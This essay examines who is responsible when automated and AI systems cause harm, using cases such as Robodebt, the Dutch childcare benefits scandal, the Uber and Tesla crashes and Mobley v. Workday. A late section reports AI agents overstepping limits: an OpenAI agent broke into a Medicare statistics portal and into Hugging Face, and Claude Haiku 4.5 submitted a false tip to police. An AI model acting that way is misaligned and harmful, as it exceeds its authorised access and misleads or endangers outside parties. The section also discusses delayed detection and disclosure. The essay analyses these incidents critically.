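The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it follows, so eventually neither its maker nor its operator may be able to predict or control it. Suppose a hiring model retrains itself every night on recruiters' choices and starts rejecting applicants from one town, in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. On Matthias's view, neither the vendor nor the employer had enough control to be blamed. Whoever wrote the employment-gap rule in the earlier example can be held responsible, because they could have counted how many women it would remove.

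Deborah Johnson, another philosopher, replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap depends on human choices, including how people decide to assign responsibility. The employer in the example chose to let the model retrain itself unattended and can be held responsible for that choice. Her reply works well when the employer was reckless, but less so when it took every reasonable precaution. The law can make even a careful employer pay, much as it can make an owner pay for a dog's bite, but compensation does not establish that anyone did wrong. A victim who wants someone to admit fault may still face the gap that Matthias described.

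In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an accident much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left a surprised crew to fly by hand. Green warned of much the same risk when he wrote about agencies that blame the supervisor of a faulty algorithm.

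The metaphor can excuse too much, though. An operator who could have prevented an accident with ordinary care still shares the blame if the company also failed. To apply the idea fairly, an investigator has to ask what an attentive person in the same position could have done.

### Public benefits

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no machine learning. It took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. Suppose she earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the scheme would count A$13,000 as unreported income. She would then have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

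Before Robodebt, staff usually checked such a discrepancy, for example with the employer, before raising a debt. The scheme removed most of these checks. Its main fault was that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone. Officials tried the method on a limited scale before the full launch in 2016, but no test of the software could have found this fault, because the program calculated the averages correctly.

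The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". It found many records of earlier objections. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. An outside law firm reached a similar view in 2018, but officials left its advice in draft. Members of the appeals tribunal had also rejected debts based on averaging. Their decisions were not public, and the department did not appeal, so no court ruled on the method until the government conceded a case in 2019.

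By then the government had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It refunded or cancelled the debts, and a settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation. The royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name and referred some people for further investigation. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had left. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then reopened the matter in 2025.

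The responsibility gap does not fit Robodebt, because the scheme followed a simple formula and lawyers had explained the problem before launch. Traceability was not the main difficulty either, because the commission could reconstruct who knew what, though only after eight years and with legal powers that no welfare recipient had.

Machine learning was only part of the cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why a score was high.

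Officials, not the model, decided what happened next. They read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, for small mistakes, and the highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. Parents who asked for their files received pages that the authority had blacked out.

In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary inquiry criticised officials, ministers, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month, but Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after an election. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in a discriminatory way, so the money went from one public body to another. Prosecutors declined to bring a criminal case against the tax authority.

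Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems responsible for the whole. Its cause differs from that of Matthias's gap, though the two may look alike to a parent. Each official, minister and judge had enough control over their own part to be responsible for it, so more predictable software would not have solved the problem. With a record of who chose nationality as an input and who approved the repayment policy, parents might at least have known whom to challenge.

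### Two fatal crashes

Fewer people usually contribute to a road accident, and the person at the wheel is easy to identify. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake. In April 2019 a Tesla went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides. The car had Autopilot engaged, a system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision.

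| | Uber, Tempe | Tesla, Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the wheel | Employee testing the car | Customer, George McGee |
| What the person was doing | Looking down, with a show streaming on a phone | Reaching for a dropped phone |
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Result for the person | Guilty plea to endangerment in 2023, three years' probation | Two-thirds of the fault |
| Result for the company | No criminal charge | One-third of the fault and $243 million in damages, under appeal |

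The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Uber crash and reported in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier path whenever the classification changed. Its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid conflicts with Uber's own system.

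These findings make Vasquez look like a moral crumple zone, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She had a brake and a clear duty to watch the road, so she did not lack control in the way Elish describes. Still, her job was to watch a machine that seldom required her to act, which Bainbridge had identified as a task people do badly. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the video it recorded of drivers. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and Arizona's weak oversight, among the contributing causes.

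A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family, so no civil jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

In the Tesla case, a jury did divide the fault. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee was travelling at about 62 miles per hour when he bent down for his phone. Tesla argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 the jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The $43 million was Tesla's share of about $130 million in total compensation.

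The trial judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and its supporters filed briefs in July. The Washington Legal Foundation, a campaign group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a company should not be punished for an accident that the jury blamed mainly on the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which three state attorneys general ask the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times compensation. If "compensation" means only Tesla's share, the limit would be about $130 million. The Chamber's page lists the appeal as pending.

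The foundation's argument is somewhat persuasive against the size of the award, but less so against holding Tesla liable at all. A driver can be mainly at fault for looking away while the manufacturer is also at fault for a design that makes looking away more likely or more dangerous.

These two cases differ too much to establish that courts have moved from blaming drivers to blaming companies. Criminal courts judge each defendant separately and require proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil jury can divide fault by percentage on weaker proof. Vasquez was also a paid safety driver, while McGee was a customer. The comparison suggests that civil cases are better suited to failures with several causes, because a jury that can assign 33 per cent of the fault to one party need not choose between the operator and the manufacturer.

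### The company that uses a tool and the company that sells it

An organisation that uses an AI system may try to pass responsibility to the software itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered the case of Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. This contradicted another page on the airline's website, and Air Canada refused to pay.

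The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline supplied no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need to know whether the chatbot used machine learning. The tribunal also did not need the airline's logs, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot.

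The decision does not bind other courts, and few disputes are as simple. Moffatt knew what the chatbot had told him and could show it was wrong, which rejected job applicants can seldom do with a hiring tool's score.

Workday, the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, sells software that employers use to process and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every application failed. He says that one rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday argued that it only sells software and that US employment discrimination law does not cover software vendors.

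The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the case continue because the law also covers an employer's agents. Anyone to whom employers delegate the rejection of applicants may be liable, whether they use people or software. The court imagined a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so without agency liability it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

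This responsibility gap differs from the one Matthias described. The imagined vendor knows exactly what its tool does, so the problem lies in the law's categories, and a court can solve it by interpreting them broadly. The order distinguishes software that takes part in decisions from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. If an employer adds a gap rule to a purchased tool, a court might therefore hold the employer responsible for the rule and the vendor for the scoring model.

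In May 2025 the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. Workday told the court that its system had handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is low, and that the court can undo the certification after seeing the evidence.

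On 22 June 2026 the court ruled that Workday could be directly liable under California law for its part in screening, whether or not its customers were also liable. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a summary by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, notes that the ruling could cover applicants in other states because Workday allegedly runs its tools from California. On 6 July the court refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate, but they establish that a vendor may have to answer that question in court, which was not certain when Mobley sued.

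### Agents that nobody was watching

Responsibility is less settled when an AI agent does something that nobody asked for. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and the failure happened during the company's own training and testing.

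Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email.

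Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed the break-in, another 29 before it told Services Australia, and nine more before the news reached the top of the government. Even if OpenAI had noticed immediately, the other two delays would have totaled more than five weeks. A named security contact on each side could have shortened both without better monitoring.

OpenAI found the Medicare incident because it was re-examining old runs after another of its agents broke into the technology company Hugging Face in July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with that investigation who say OpenAI noticed the break-in only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. The logs were good enough to reconstruct what the agents had done, but nobody read them in time to stop them. No team of people could read billions of runs, so timely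 detection has to depend on automated checks.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. The company also said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects the company's statements and press reports. The Australian government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and looked into whether the break-in was illegal. Offences of unauthorised access usually depend on what a person knew or intended, a test that is hard to apply if nobody told the agent to break in. The law firm Sparke Helmore considers it a new and evolving question how Australia's criminal and privacy laws apply to such incidents.

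The break-in itself is probably the best case for a responsibility gap among those discussed here. Johnson's reply still has force, because people at OpenAI chose to give an agent internet access without the usual safeguards. There is no such gap for the month between OpenAI's internal record and its email, because people knew about the break-in and could have reported it.

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

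Here two organisations held matching records, so the police could confirm the company's account and that the tip had misled nobody. The spam filter had prevented harm that Anthropic's own controls had failed to prevent. Anthropic said it was changing its training. It also notified each government agency affected by similar incidents and briefed the White House. These steps are reasonable, but Anthropic chose them itself, and no outside body had decided what it owed the police.

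### Who holds the evidence

Records helped in nearly all of these cases, but the people who needed them seldom had them. In the Tesla case, crash data were missing for years. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes how the company told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data, which a hacker working for them then recovered from a chip in the car. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, and attributed its earlier denial to an honest mistake. Electrek (2025), a trade site often critical of Tesla, quotes the plaintiffs' expert as saying that the company had everything "within minutes of this crash".

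The plaintiffs could find the data because they had the car. A rejected job applicant has no such hardware, and the Workday case shows how little she may be able to obtain. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes an order of 29 May 2026 in which the judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests. The judge reasoned that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Workday's public mention of its bias testing did not oblige it to disclose the results.

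The plaintiffs also wanted data on people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. The judge refused this too, because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from those customers. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, and the judge encouraged everyone to cooperate. She ordered Workday to hand over official reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire its staff, but those reports show little about applicants to other companies.

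Confidentiality may encourage a company to look for faults, as with the privileged reviews that DLA Piper suggests to employers. But a company should not be able to cite its tests in public to reassure customers and then keep the results secret when someone challenges them. The judge applied existing law on legal advice, so changing the rule would probably take legislation or a higher court's decision.

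Even a willing company may be unable to explain a decision. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes a typical AI-assisted decision as a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions, often controlled by different organisations. The deployer's log may record the AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, instructions, retrieved documents and thresholds. If the vendor has since updated the model, running the same CV again may give a different answer. An employer could then be legally required to explain a rejection that only its supplier could reconstruct.

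Lawmakers usually assign duties to the organisation that deals with the public, while technical records stay with whoever runs each component. Participants in GAO's forum wanted contracts that guarantee access to a vendor's tests, and these could also cover version histories and logs. Courts can also hold missing evidence against the party that should have kept it. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a court can presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. The directive covers software, but it applies to harm such as injury and property damage, so it would not help applicants who claim discrimination.

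Logs can also distort blame, because they tend to record operators in more detail than managers. Uber's camera recorded where Vasquez was looking second by second. No comparable device recorded the discussions in which managers cut the crew to one person or decided how often to review the footage. An investigator who starts with the most detailed record will start with the operator. Organisations could reduce this imbalance by recording who approved each safety setting, staffing level and threshold, and why.

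Named roles have the same weakness. Vasquez's role was clear, so it was easy to hold her responsible, but Uber had no safety manager for its test programme at the time. In Robodebt, many senior people had titles that implied responsibility, yet warnings still did not reach anyone who would act on them. Naming a supervisor may only decide in advance who will be blamed, unless that person can stop the system and someone above them must respond in writing when they report a problem.

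The quality of the records also affects how an organisation can defend itself. Diakopoulos observes that a weak audit method makes it easier for the organisation to contest the findings. Matching records from two independent parties, as in the Philadelphia incident, are much harder to dispute than a single reconstruction by an expert hired by one side.

### Which failures become public cases

These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often responsibility can be traced. Inquiries follow scandals that affect thousands of people or bring down governments. A lawsuit needs a victim who knows that something went wrong, can afford to sue and refuses to settle.

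Tesla's settlements have limited the public record of who was responsible for crashes. Many similar cases ended before trial because a court dismissed them or the company settled, according to Fortune (2025). In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs would have accepted $60 million, but Tesla refused and lost four times as much at trial. In September 2026 it settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the car's driver. No jury will now decide how to divide the fault in that case, and the settlement terms are confidential, according to 凤凰网.

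Settlements can also make record-keeping look worse than it is. Suppose 100 systems fail, 50 with good logs and 50 with poor ones. If organisations quickly settle or correct 40 of the cases with good logs but only 10 of those with poor logs, the remaining public cases will be 10 with good logs and 40 with poor ones. A reader of court reports would conclude that 80 per cent of failures involve poor logs, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

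Disclosure by companies also biases the number of known incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old logs, reported what they found, and got bad publicity for it. A company that never searches may appear to have a better record, so the number partly depends on how hard each company looked.

Many affected people never find out that AI was involved, and most rejected applicants have nobody to find out for them. Court papers in the Workday case, however, describe a process in which people who want to join the case need to know only that they were over 40 when they applied through the platform. An administrator then checks whether the employer had used Workday's AI features, and the employer checks whether the tool had declined to recommend the applicant.
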